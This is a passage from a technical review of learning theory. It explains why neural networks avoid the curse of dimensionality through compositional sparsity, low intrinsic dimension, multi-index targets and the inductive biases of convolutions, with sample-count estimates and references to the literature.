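The dimension enters only through its logarithm, so the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy grows polynomially with $d$. The bound therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality, but it is extremely weak. For eight inputs and a typical error of 0.1, it requires $10^{28}$ samples, ignoring constants, while Stone's rate, which assumes no tree, requires a million. The bound improves on Stone's rate only at around a hundred inputs, where both require more than $10^{50}$ samples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are slower than the classical ones and do not know whether they are the best possible for networks of this kind. We still have no useful guarantee for compositional targets in the setting closest to practice.

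### Every efficient program is a composition

This matters only if practical targets are compositionally sparse. Danhofer and colleagues argue that they are, using a theorem that Poggio and Maia Fraser had conjectured in 2024: every function that a program can compute in a number of steps polynomial in the length of its input is compositionally sparse.

The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and rewrites one cell at a time according to a fixed table of rules. The content of a cell at the next step depends only on what that cell and its two neighbours hold now, and on whether the machine is at one of these cells and, if so, its internal state. A small circuit of logic gates, the same for every cell, can compute this. Using one copy of the circuit for each cell at each step, about $T^2$ copies reproduce a run of $T$ steps. A more careful construction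 needs only about $T\log T$ gates.

We can then replace any gate with $k$ inputs by a tree of $k-1$ two-input gates. For example, an AND of twelve inputs becomes eleven two-input ANDs. Each two-input gate is one step of the composition, and if $T$ is polynomial in the input length, so is the number of these gates.

A ReLU network can compute such a circuit gate by gate. On zeros and ones, $\max(0,a+b-1)$ equals "a AND b", $1-\max(0,1-a-b)$ equals "a OR b", and $1-a$ equals "NOT a". Each gate needs at most one unit and is exact, so errors don't build up, however deep the circuit is.

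Adding two 64-bit numbers shows how much this can save. A table of all possible sums would have $2^{128}$ entries, or about $3\times10^{38}$. The method taught in school works from right to left, combining two digits and a carry at each step. In binary, five logic gates per position are enough, so the whole sum takes 320 gates.

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions of $d$ bits need on the order of $2^d/d$ logic gates to compute, which is about $10^{28}$ for 100 bits. Assuming that a short program can compute the target therefore excludes nearly all functions, including the bump functions used to prove the lower bounds.

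It also solves the problem of sample size, at least in principle. There are at most $(16(s+d)^2)^s$ circuits with $s$ gates and $d$ inputs, because each gate computes one of 16 functions of two bits and takes its inputs from at most $s+d$ places. By a standard counting argument, if a circuit from a list of $M$ fits about $10\ln M$ random examples perfectly, it will very probably be right on at least 90 per cent of new ones. For 10,000 gates and 100 inputs, this takes about two million examples.

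### Why the theorem explains less than it seems to

The counting argument assumes that we can find a small circuit that fits the data, which may be impossible in practice. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn certain small circuits from examples, even though these circuits are as compositionally sparse as the adder. So if networks can learn to recognise dogs but not to break a good cipher, compositional sparsity does not explain the difference, because both functions have it. Danhofer and colleagues accept this and describe compositional sparsity as necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning.

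Danhofer and colleagues suggest that a composition of small functions is easier to learn when the training data include the intermediate results. If the data for addition include every carry, each step is a function of three bits with only eight possible inputs, and a handful of examples is enough to learn it. Eran Malach proved more generally in 2023 that for every efficiently computable function, there is a set of training texts from which even a linear model that predicts one symbol at a time can learn it. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that language models benefit from writing out their reasoning for the same reason. This is plausible for text, since people often write down how they reached a conclusion, but a photograph labelled "dog" contains no such steps.

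A second difficulty is that the tree argument needs steps that are Lipschitz functions of real numbers, because otherwise small errors at one level can become large ones at the next. Logic gates work on bits, and converting a real number into bits is a discontinuous operation. Between 0 and 1, the twentieth binary digit of $x$ changes about a million times. Danhofer and colleagues combine the two theorems to conclude that deep networks of polynomial size can approximate every efficiently computable function, "Boolean or real-valued". For real-valued functions this doesn't follow directly, because the circuit theorem doesn't provide smooth steps. Poggio is more careful in a later version, where he gives the network the digits of $x$ as inputs, so that the conversion takes place outside the network.

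Without some condition on smoothness, the idea of composition loses its meaning for real-valued functions. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s that every continuous function on the unit cube has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{2d+1} g\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j\,\phi_k(x_j)\Bigr),$$

where $g$ and the $\phi_k$ are continuous functions of one variable and only $g$ depends on $f$. For 100 variables this amounts to about 40,000 steps with at most two inputs each. If any continuous step were allowed, every continuous function would therefore be compositionally sparse, including the hardest bump function. The catch is that $g$ and the $\phi_k$ can be extremely rough, even for a smooth target. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* quotes a theorem of Anatoli Vitushkin that makes this precise. For every $r\ge1$ there are functions with $r$ continuous derivatives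 that no composition of equally smooth functions of fewer variables can reproduce.

The same review points out that one function can have several decompositions. For $xy>-1$,

$$\arctan x-\arctan y=\arctan\frac{x-y}{1+xy}.$$

The left side subtracts two functions of one variable, while the right side applies a function of one variable to a fraction that involves both variables. Mhaskar and colleagues conclude that it is "not meaningful to ask whether a function is compositional or not". One can only ask whether it fits a particular arrangement of steps. A badly chosen arrangement can make the problem harder, for example by turning a function of three variables into a step with five inputs.

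The tree argument assumes that the network's connections already match the target function's tree, but a person designing a network usually doesn't know that tree. Eight inputs can be arranged into a knockout tournament in 315 ways, and 128 inputs in more than $10^{177}$. Poggio and colleagues reply that the network only has to contain the right tree among its connections, which a large fully connected network does. But such a network has many more parameters than the tree needs, and training has to find the connections that matter. Researchers study whether training finds them by using artificial data with a known tree, such as the random hierarchy model.

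For images we have a good guess about which inputs belong together, because related pixels are usually close to each other. Convolutional networks use this by connecting each unit to only a small patch of the layer below. They also use the same weights for every patch. Poggio and colleagues tested which of the two features matters more by training two five-layer convolutional networks, one with shared weights and one without, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks, so local connections seem to have contributed more than weight sharing. Transformers, which can combine information from any part of an image in a single layer, have since also done very well on images, so a network doesn't need local connections fixed in advance. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that transformers learn a sparse arrangement by concentrating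 on a few relevant pieces of the input at each step.

### Training as a search for simple programs

If efficiently computable functions are compositions of small steps, and deep networks can carry out such steps, training may be a kind of programming. Some researchers have proposed that deep learning succeeds because it is a workable way to search for simple programs that explain the data.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal version of such a search. It considers every program that reproduces the observations and gives each a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so that short programs dominate the prediction. No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish. The hypothesis is that gradient descent finds similar solutions by a completely different method.

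The best evidence comes from studying how trained networks compute their answers. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest, as if it had memorised a table. Much later in training, it began to answer the remaining pairs correctly too. Alethea Power and colleagues had discovered this delayed improvement a year earlier and named it grokking.

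Nanda and colleagues found that the final network used trigonometry. It placed each number on a circle as an angle, added the angles with identities such as

$$\cos(u+v)=\cos u\cos v-\sin u\sin v,$$

and then chose the answer whose angle matched best. The table and the trigonometric method fit the training pairs equally well, so something other than the data must have favoured the second. Part of the explanation is probably that the training procedure penalised large weights.

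Researchers have found similar structures in larger networks. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) traced the connections in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found a unit that responds to cars and takes its input from units for wheels, windows and car bodies, which depend on units for simpler shapes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first formed an internal representation of Texas, then used it to produce the answer, Austin.

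These cases show that training can produce step-by-step methods that nobody put into the network. They are weaker evidence about high dimensions, because modular addition has only two inputs. Researchers also tend to report the parts of a network they understood, so the rest may work differently. Nobody has shown which notion of simplicity gradient descent favours, and without one the hypothesis yields few testable predictions. It also doesn't explain why training fails to find a program that computes a cipher, even though such a program can be very short. A preference for simple programs can therefore be at most part of the explanation. Something in the data, or in how the network responds to small changes in its weights, must also guide the search towards the right programs.

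### The argument from physics

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argued that target functions should be simple because most data come from the physical world, and the laws of physics have a special form. The formula for the energy of a system, from which physicists derive its behaviour, is usually a polynomial of degree four or less. It is also local, meaning that things interact directly only with their immediate surroundings.

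These two properties greatly reduce the number of parameters. A general polynomial of degree four in a million variables, one for each pixel of an image, has about $4\times10^{22}$ coefficients. Restricting it to products of two variables leaves about $5\times10^{11}$ pairs. If only neighbouring pixels on the grid interact, two million pairs remain. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick add that complicated data often arise through a series of simple steps, each depending only on the one before. They suggest that a deep network can reverse these steps one layer at a time.

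A simple physical process does not guarantee a simple rule for inferring causes from observations, because reversing a calculation can be much harder than carrying it out. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is a short calculation, but nobody knows an efficient method for recovering them from their product on an ordinary computer.

Poggio and colleagues also doubt this argument, although it would support their theory. They point out that a series of generating steps is not the same as a hierarchy of functions with few inputs, so their theorems do not apply to it. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to the state of their neighbours, follows a simple local rule but can carry out any computation, so local rules alone guarantee little about the functions they produce. The target also depends on the question asked about the image. One can ask whether a photograph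 shows a dog, but one can also ask for an arbitrary function of its pixels, which the physics of light and fur does not constrain.

They themselves conjecture that the structure comes from the brain. A neuron cannot connect to every point of the visual field, so the brain has to process images through many local steps. The questions people ask about images, and the words they use for the answers, would then be ones that local steps can handle. This might explain why networks are good at recognising dogs, but it does little to explain their success in predicting the shapes of proteins, which no brain evolved to do.

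## The view that the relevant dimension is small

Compositional sparsity limits how many inputs each step of a calculation uses. In two other explanations, only a few dimensions matter overall. A photograph of a teapot on a turntable may have a million pixels, but if nothing except the turntable moves, a single angle determines them all. The inputs then have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they lie on or near a curved surface that needs only $k$ local coordinates, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. In other problems, the inputs may vary freely in all $d$ directions, but the target is a multi-index function, which depends on only a few weighted sums of the input coordinates. Low intrinsic dimension helps many methods, including some very simple ones, while multi-index functions give networks a provable advantage over a large family of competing methods.

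### Local coordinates

A point on a sphere has three coordinates, but two are enough to identify it if we know roughly where it is. On the half of the sphere $x^2+y^2+z^2=1$ where $x>0$, for example, $y$ and $z$ determine $x$. Six overlapping hemispheres, each with two coordinates, cover the whole sphere, like the maps in an atlas. A surface that we can cover this way, with $k$ coordinates for each map, is a $k$-dimensional manifold.

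Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, build a network that works with such maps. They cover the manifold with small balls around centres $c_1,\dots,c_M$, so that the piece inside each ball is nearly flat. On piece $i$, $k$ weighted sums of the inputs serve as local coordinates, which we can write as $V_i^{\mathsf T}(x-c_i)$. One part of the network computes the distance from $x$ to each centre and so finds the pieces that contain $x$. Another part evaluates a polynomial $P_i$ in the $k$ local coordinates. A third multiplies the two results and adds them up:

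$$f(x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1_i(x)\,P_i\bigl(V_i^{\mathsf T}(x-c_i)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathbf 1_i(x)$ is 1 inside ball $i$ and 0 outside, apart from a narrow ramp at the edge. Where balls overlap, the sum of their polynomials approximates the target.

Up to logarithmic factors, the network needs about $\varepsilon^{-k/r}+d$ parameters for a target with $r$ bounded derivatives. The input dimension $d$ no longer appears in the exponent. But the number of balls depends on the manifold's area and how sharply it bends, so a tightly crumpled manifold can require many parameters even if $k$ is small.

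The number of samples falls in the same way. In the calculation behind Stone's rate, each cell of side $h$ contained about $nh^d$ samples. Data on a $k$-dimensional surface occupy only about $h^{-k}$ cells, so each occupied cell contains about $nh^k$ samples. Balancing the errors as before gives a squared error of order

$$n^{-2r/(2r+k)},$$

which Chen and colleagues prove for their networks up to a logarithmic factor.

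*Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) obtains this rate for sets that need not be smooth. It uses the Minkowski dimension, which is $k$ if covering the set takes about $h^{-k}$ boxes of side $h$. The Koch curve, a jagged fractal, takes four times as many boxes when their side shrinks to a third, so its dimension is $\log 4/\log 3\approx1.26$. The paper also proves that no method can have a better exponent on all sets of dimension $k$.

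Suppose that $d=1{,}000$, $k=20$ and $r=2$, and that we want a typical error of 0.1. Ignoring constants, Stone's rate requires $10^{502}$ samples if the inputs fill the whole space, but only $10^{12}$ if they lie on the surface. A trillion labelled examples is still more than almost any project could collect. With four bounded derivatives instead of two, the figures fall to $10^{252}$ and $10^7$, so smoothness helps a great deal once $k$ is moderate.

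Chen and colleagues use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, as their motivating example. By the same formula, 1.2 million samples are enough for about 8 intrinsic dimensions if $r=2$ and about 16 if $r=4$. Nakada and Imaizumi estimate between 9 and 37 intrinsic dimensions for two collections of much smaller images, depending on the collection and the method.

The constants in these bounds are also large. Nakada and Imaizumi's bound on the number of parameters contains the factor $d^k$, which is $10^{60}$ in our example. It arises because they use polynomials in all $d$ variables, which are accurate only on boxes whose side shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. They describe the constant as polynomial in $d$, which is true for fixed $k$, but it is still enormous when $k$ is 20. Both theorems also assume that training finds the network with the smallest error on the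 samples. So low intrinsic dimension removes $d$ from the exponent, but these theorems do not come close to predicting how many samples a real network needs.

### Data near a surface

Real images contain noise, so they cannot lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface, but it is enough for them to lie close to one relative to the accuracy required. A sheet of paper is three-dimensional, but anyone measuring to the nearest centimetre can treat it as two-dimensional. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) makes this precise for a $k$-dimensional set thickened by $\delta$ in every direction. The thickened set has the Minkowski dimension $d$ of the surrounding space, yet the number of boxes needed to cover it still grows like $h^{-k}$ as long as their side $h$ is at least $3\delta$. The size of the network depends on this number only at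 the scale that the desired accuracy requires.

We can also ignore rare inputs. *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) leaves out a small fraction $\tau$ of the inputs and counts only the boxes that cover the rest. If the target and the network's output both stay between $-1$ and $1$, the squared error on an ignored input is at most 4, so ignoring these inputs adds at most $4\tau$ to the average squared error.

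The main example is a Gaussian distribution that spreads in every direction, but less in each direction than in the one before. If the standard deviation in direction $i$ falls like $e^{-\theta i}$, the effective dimension for $n$ samples is about $\sqrt{(\log n)/\theta}$. For a decrease of ten per cent per direction, this gives 12 for a million samples and 17 for a trillion. The dimension grows with $n$ because more data allow a smaller error, so directions that were negligible begin to matter.

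The result helps only when the standard deviation falls quickly. If it falls like $1/i^2$, the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives an effective dimension of $n^{3/4}$, or more than 30,000 for a million samples.

### Nearest neighbours adapt too

Methods other than neural networks also benefit from low dimension. If $n$ samples lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest sample is about $n^{-1/k}$, whatever $d$ is. A method that copies the value at the nearest sample, or averages the values at several nearby ones, therefore benefits without finding coordinates on the surface. Chen and colleagues list proofs of this kind for nearest neighbours, local linear regression, Gaussian processes and some kernel methods.

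Networks do have some theoretical advantages. The proofs for nearest neighbours cover only Lipschitz functions ($r=1$), for which our example requires $10^{22}$ samples instead of $10^{12}$. But local linear regression, which fits a plane to the samples around each new input, achieves the rate for $r=2$. Nakada and Imaizumi point out that their theorem covers fractals, while the theorems for the other methods require more regular sets. The other methods may still work on fractals, since the difference is only in what has been proved. They also ran a simulation in which networks were more accurate than nearest neighbours and a kernel method, but it had only five inputs and at most 300 samples, so it is weak evidence about high dimensions.

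Low intrinsic dimension therefore explains why learning from high-dimensional data is possible at all, but gives little reason to choose a neural network over nearest neighbours.

### Composition on low-dimensional sets

Composition can give such a reason, and Nagler and Langer combine it with low intrinsic dimension in a single theorem. They allow each step of the calculation to have many inputs if the values it receives lie on a low-dimensional set. This often happens automatically. If the original inputs lie on a 20-dimensional set and the first steps are Lipschitz, the outputs of those steps also lie on a set of dimension at most 20, even if there are hundreds of outputs.

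Consider a target that first computes 100 features, each from three inputs, and then combines all of them in one final step. Suppose the features have two bounded derivatives and the final step has four. For an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants:

| What we assume | Samples |
|---|---|
| Composition only | $10^{27}$ |
| 20 intrinsic dimensions only | $10^{12}$ |
| Both | $10^7$ |

The combined theorem uses both the 20 dimensions and the four derivatives of the final step. Composition alone leaves the final step as a function of 100 variables, while intrinsic dimension alone reduces the target to 20 variables but leaves it no smoother than its roughest step. As in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, the hardest step determines the rate, but Nagler and Langer measure each step's difficulty by its intrinsic dimension divided by its smoothness.

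Their networks are also closer to ordinary ones because they are fully connected and can be deep. Most earlier constructions for low-dimensional sets needed very wide networks with few connections. Tang's narrow, fully connected construction extends to manifolds as well. Nagler and Langer also reduce the logarithmic factors, which can have a large effect. With ten inputs and $r=1$, an older bound of the form $n^{-1/6}(\log n)^4$ increases until there are more than ten billion samples, so it gives no useful guarantee before then.

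### Targets with a few relevant directions

Now suppose that the inputs really do fill all $d$ dimensions, but that the target has the form

$$f(x)=g(Lx),$$

where $L$ is a table of weights with $s$ rows and $d$ columns. The function $g$, known as the link function, then has only $s$ inputs. If $s=1$, the target is $g(u\cdot x)$ for a single direction $u$. Multi-index functions are compositions whose first step is linear. That step may use every input, so it isn't sparse, but it is as smooth as a function can be.

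Nearest-neighbour methods work poorly when the target depends on only a few of many input directions. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 independent standard Gaussian variables and the target depends on one direction. The squared distance between two samples averages about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 90, and the relevant direction contributes only about 2 on average. The 999 directions that don't affect the target therefore largely determine which sample is nearest.

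Common kernel methods have a related difficulty. They predict with a sum

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

in which the similarity measure $K$ depends only on the lengths of $x$ and $x_i$ and the angle between them. If we rotate all the data, the predictions rotate with them, so the method treats every direction alike.

Suppose the target is $g(u\cdot x)$, where $g$ is a polynomial of degree $p$. The part of the target that lower-degree polynomials cannot explain changes with the direction $u$, and over all directions these parts span a space of about $d^p/p!$ dimensions. The kernel method can only combine the $n$ functions $K(x,x_i)$, none of which depends on $u$. By the same projection argument that Barron used for fixed blocks, these combinations capture at most a fraction of about $n\,p!/d^p$ of the part's squared size, on average over all directions. With 1,000 variables, degree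 4 and a million samples, this limit is about 0.002 per cent. The method needs tens of billions of samples to learn this part, even though the target depends on a single direction, which 1,000 numbers describe.

*How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) shows that if the number of samples grows only as a fixed power of the dimension, common rotationally invariant kernels can learn at most low-degree polynomials, even from noiseless data.

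A network can turn its units towards the relevant direction during training. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) proves this for polynomials of degree 4 that depend on one direction, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. With about $d^{3.1}$ samples, where $d$ is the number of input variables, a shallow network trained by gradient descent can reach an error that these kernels cannot reach with far fewer than $d^4$ samples. For 1,000 variables, $d^4$ is about 500 times $d^{3.1}$, ignoring constants. Other analyses prove much larger gaps but usually simplify the training more. The bound on kernels does not apply to kernel methods that adapt their similarity measure to the target.

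### Search, then fit

*Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) uses a simplified network to explain how gradient descent finds a direction. The network has one unit, with the correct link function $g$ but the wrong direction $\theta$. The inputs are $d$ independent Gaussian variables, and $\theta$ and the correct direction $u$ both have length 1. Their overlap $m=\theta\cdot u$ is 1 when the two directions match, but only about $1/\sqrt d$ at a random starting point, or 0.03 for 1,000 variables.

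We can write $g$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials $h_0,h_1,h_2,\dots$, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. Apart from scaling, the first four are $1$, $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. If $\alpha_j$ is the coefficient of $h_j$, the average product of the unit's output and the target is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j^2\,m^j.$$

Reducing the squared error means increasing this sum. The information exponent $\ell$ is the smallest $j\ge1$ with $\alpha_j$ nonzero. Near the start of training, the slope of the sum is about $m^{\ell-1}$, which is of order 1 if $\ell=1$, about 0.03 if $\ell=2$, and about 0.001 if $\ell=3$. A smaller slope is harder to distinguish from random error in the gradient, so training needs more samples.

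Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath worked out how many samples gradient descent needs if it uses each one only once. The table gives their results, ignoring constants, and the last column shows the case of 1,000 variables.

| Link function | $\ell$ | Samples | $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1 | $d$ | 1,000 |
| $z^2$ | 2 | $d\log d$ | 7,000 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 1,000,000 |

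For $\ell\ge3$ the general formula is $d^{\ell-1}$. Alex Damian and colleagues later reduced it to $d^{\ell/2}$ by smoothing the error landscape, which gives about 32,000 samples for the last row.

Nearly all of the training goes into this search. Once the overlap is substantial, the slope is no longer small and the unit turns quickly towards $u$. The network then has to fit $g$, a function of one variable. By Stone's rate with $r=2$, this takes only about 300 samples for an error of 0.1. In many of the analyses, researchers fit $g$ by freezing the first layer and training only the weights in the final sum, which is an ordinary least-squares problem.

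### Staircases

With several relevant directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. Compare two functions of 1,000 variables, each of which takes the values $-1$ and $1$ at random:

$$f_1=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,\qquad f_2=x_1x_2x_3.$$

Both functions depend on the same three variables. In $f_1$, $x_1$ is easy to spot because the function is larger on average when $x_1=1$. At first, neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ affects the average in this way. But among the samples with $x_1=1$, the function equals $1+x_2+x_2x_3$, so $x_2$ now affects the average. Among those that also have $x_2=1$, the function equals $2+x_3$, so $x_3$ can be spotted too.

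No such sequence exists for $f_2$. Fixing $x_1=1$ leaves $x_2x_3$, which averages zero whether $x_2$ is $1$ or $-1$. A learner that knows one of the three variables still cannot detect either of the others separately. It has to recognise the whole combination, and there are about 166 million ways to choose three variables from 1,000.

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues coined the name "staircase" for functions like $f_1$, whose terms each add one new variable to those in earlier terms. A function's leap is the largest number of new variables it introduces at once, which is 1 for $f_1$ and 3 for $f_2$. A network trained on $f_1$ can first build units that respond to $x_1$, then use them to detect $x_2$, and so on. Its error falls in stages, with a plateau before the network learns each new variable.

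With a leap of 1, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to $d$. For a larger leap $\lambda$, Bruna and Hsu give the number as $d^{\lambda-1}$ in one part of their survey and $d^\lambda$ in another, so $f_2$ needs between a million and a billion samples.

This partly explains why training finds some compositions and not others, which the compositional view did not. Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ are compositionally sparse, and $f_2$ has the shorter formula, but gradient descent can reach the answer one step at a time only for $f_1$. Danhofer and colleagues cite staircase functions as a class of compositionally sparse functions that layer-by-layer training can learn in polynomial time. The theorems cannot establish whether recognising a dog or predicting a word is more like $f_1$ or $f_2$.

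### Using the same data twice

The sample counts in the table are for training that uses each sample once. Ordinary training goes over the same data many times, which can make the search much easier.

The information exponent depends on how we express the labels. Take $y=z^3-3z$, where $z=u\cdot x$. The labels have no correlation with $z$ or with $z^2-1$, so $\ell=3$. But $y^2$ is correlated with $z^2-1$, since the average of $y^2(z^2-1)$ is 36, so a learner that squares the labels first faces a problem with exponent 2. The generative exponent is the smallest exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. It is at most 2 for polynomials in $z$ of any degree.

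Gradient descent can carry out such a transformation without anyone programming it. For a unit with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$, and a simple loss that rewards correlation with the labels, the gradient on a sample $(x,y)$ is

$$-a\,y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x,$$

which is proportional to $y$. After a step of size $\rho$, the gradient on the same sample becomes

$$-a\,y\,\sigma'\bigl(w\cdot x+\rho\,a\,y\,|x|^2\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\bigr)\,x.$$

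The label now also appears inside $\sigma'$, so the gradient depends nonlinearly on $y$. Since $|x|^2$ is about $d$, a step size of about $1/d$ is enough for this dependence to matter.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) was one of several works that year to develop this idea. Bruna and Hsu report that reusing batches reduces the number of samples needed to roughly $d$ whenever the generative exponent is at most 2. For the cubic above with 1,000 variables, that means thousands of samples instead of a million.

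Transforming the labels doesn't help with $f_2$, though, because its labels are all $-1$ or $1$, and every function of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the result to several directions in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*. They prove that a shallow network can learn most polynomials of a few directions with about $d$ samples and $d^2$ computing time, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$. An earlier guarantee for networks required $d^2$ samples. No method can succeed with fewer than about $d$ samples, because describing even one direction takes $d$ numbers.

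The proof also shows why the length of the search matters. Early in training, each gradient step multiplies every unit's weights by approximately the same matrix, which depends on the samples. Suppose this matrix multiplies one relevant direction by 1, another by 0.8, and 998 irrelevant ones by 0.4. At the start, the irrelevant part of a typical unit's weights is about 32 times as large as the component in either relevant direction. After ten steps, the first relevant component, the second and the irrelevant part have sizes in the ratio 1 to 0.11 to 0.003, so the weights lie mostly in the two relevant directions. After fifty steps, the second component is only about 0.00001 times the first, and nearly all the units' weights lie along the first direction. Training must therefore stop the search at an intermediate time and then fit the output weights.

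The theorem gives the best sample count for networks, but it excludes staircase targets, in which the network can detect some directions only after it has found others. These targets make step-by-step learning attractive, and Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend their method to them.

### Idealised inputs and simplified training

Nearly all these results assume that the inputs are independent Gaussian variables, independent random signs, or evenly spread over a sphere. Images don't fit these assumptions, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Bruna and Hsu report that much the same results hold for a single direction if the distribution is spherically symmetric, or if it is close to Gaussian and the information exponent is at most 2. Recent work considers broader families, such as the log-concave distributions in *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave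 Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026). Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a cube, but natural images are unlikely to follow one.

The training is usually artificial too. Most proofs assume that the output weights stay fixed while the first layer trains, or that one layer learns much faster than the other. Mahankali and colleagues use ordinary gradient descent, but their network's output weights are fixed and equal. Margalit Glasgow proved a result for a standard shallow network whose two layers train together, but only for learning the product of two random signs, for which about $d$ samples are enough. Most of the theorems also concern shallow networks, while the networks people use for images and text are deep.

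A more basic difficulty is that $L$ computes fixed weighted sums of the original inputs. A dog can appear anywhere in a photograph, and the pixels that matter change with its position, so a small set of weighted pixel sums is unlikely to be enough to detect it. A more realistic target would be $g(\Phi(x))$, where $\Phi$ computes a few nonlinear features, such as whether an ear or a muzzle appears anywhere in the image. The sample counts for $g(Lx)$ do not apply to such targets.

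## The view that architecture and training supply the right preferences

Another explanation for the success of neural networks is that, among the many functions that fit the data, they tend to produce ones that suit the problems people care about. Convolutional networks are the clearest example. They apply the same small detector at every position, so they can detect an ear anywhere in a photograph. On this view, neural networks don't need any special power of approximation, which fits the advice of Kratsios and colleagues to compare architectures by their inductive bias.

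### What a convolution assumes

A layer for a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image might have one unit for each of the 1,024 positions. If every unit receives the whole image, each has 1,024 weights and a shift, so the layer has 1,049,600 parameters. If each unit receives only the 3 by 3 patch around its own position, it has nine weights and a shift, so the layer has 10,240 parameters. A convolution also gives all the units the same nine weights and shift, which leaves 10 parameters for the layer. These form a filter, which detects one small pattern at any position.

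A practical layer has many filters, and with 64 the three designs need about 67 million, 655,360 and 640 parameters. A network with small patches can still combine distant parts of the image by stacking layers, because each unit in a second such layer depends on a 5 by 5 patch, each unit in a third on a 7 by 7 patch, and so on.

Locality, the restriction to patches, suits targets that can be built from groups of neighbouring pixels. Weight sharing suits targets for which a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Researchers separate the two effects using locally connected networks, which have locality but no weight sharing.

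### Locality changes the exponent

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, considered targets of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_i g_i(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a patch of $t$ neighbouring inputs. They tried to learn such targets with kernel methods that imitate networks with one hidden layer and patches of size $s$. The imitation is exact for extremely wide networks with a suitable scaling. Training then moves each weight so little that the output stays nearly linear in the weights, and gradient descent makes the same predictions as a kernel method. The similarity measure in this case is called the neural tangent kernel.

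If $s$ is at least $t$ and the functions $g_i$ have about $r$ derivatives, the squared error on noiseless data falls as

$$n^{-2r/s}.$$

The patch size $s$ replaces the input dimension $d$ in the formula. For $r=2$ and a typical error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, patches of nine pixels require about 32,000 samples. If the patch is the whole image of 1,024 pixels, the formula gives $10^{512}$ samples.

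One can derive the rate by counting waves. With $n$ samples, the kernel method recovers about $n$ of the waves that make up the target, starting with the slowest. There are about $k^s$ waves of $s$ variables with frequency up to $k$, so $n$ samples reach a frequency of about $n^{1/s}$. The error is whatever the target contains above that frequency. For a target with about $r$ derivatives, the squared size of a wave of frequency $k$ is typically $k^{-(2r+s)}$, so for $s=t$ the error is about

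$$\int_{n^{1/s}}^{\infty}k^{s-1}\,k^{-(2r+s)}\,dk\;\sim\;n^{-2r/s}.$$

The exponent depends on the filter's patch size, not the target's, because the kernel method cannot adapt to a target that uses fewer pixels than the filter covers. If the filter is smaller than the target's patches, adding data eventually stops reducing the error.

Favero and colleagues derived the rate partly with non-rigorous methods from physics, but their simulations agreed with it from a few hundred samples. Smaller filters also made the error fall faster on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their target functions are simpler than real ones, though, because each is a sum of separate contributions from each patch. Such a function can depend on whether an image contains an ear and a muzzle, but not on whether the ear is above the muzzle.

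Weight sharing left the exponent unchanged, but it reduced the number of samples needed by a factor equal to the number of patches when the target used the same function $g$ in every patch. A locally connected method, unlike a convolutional one, has to learn $g$ again at each location.

### What symmetry saves

Weight sharing is one way to use a symmetry. A target is invariant under a group of transformations if none of them changes its value, as when moving a dog within a photograph leaves the label "dog" correct. (A set of transformations is a group if we can undo each one, and if applying two in a row gives another member of the set.)

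*Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) calculates how many samples a kernel method saves by treating all shifted copies of an image alike. The images wrap around at the edges, so an image with $d$ pixels has $d$ possible shifts. To learn the part of a target function that is a polynomial of degree $\ell$, an ordinary kernel method needs more than about $d^\ell$ samples, while one that treats shifted copies alike needs only about $d^{\ell-1}$. For 1,000 pixels and degree 3, this reduces the number of samples from about a billion to about a million.

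Adding every shifted copy of each image to the training data gives exactly the same predictions as using the invariant kernel. Training an ordinary kernel method and then averaging its predictions over all shifts brings no significant gain, so the method has to use the symmetry during training.

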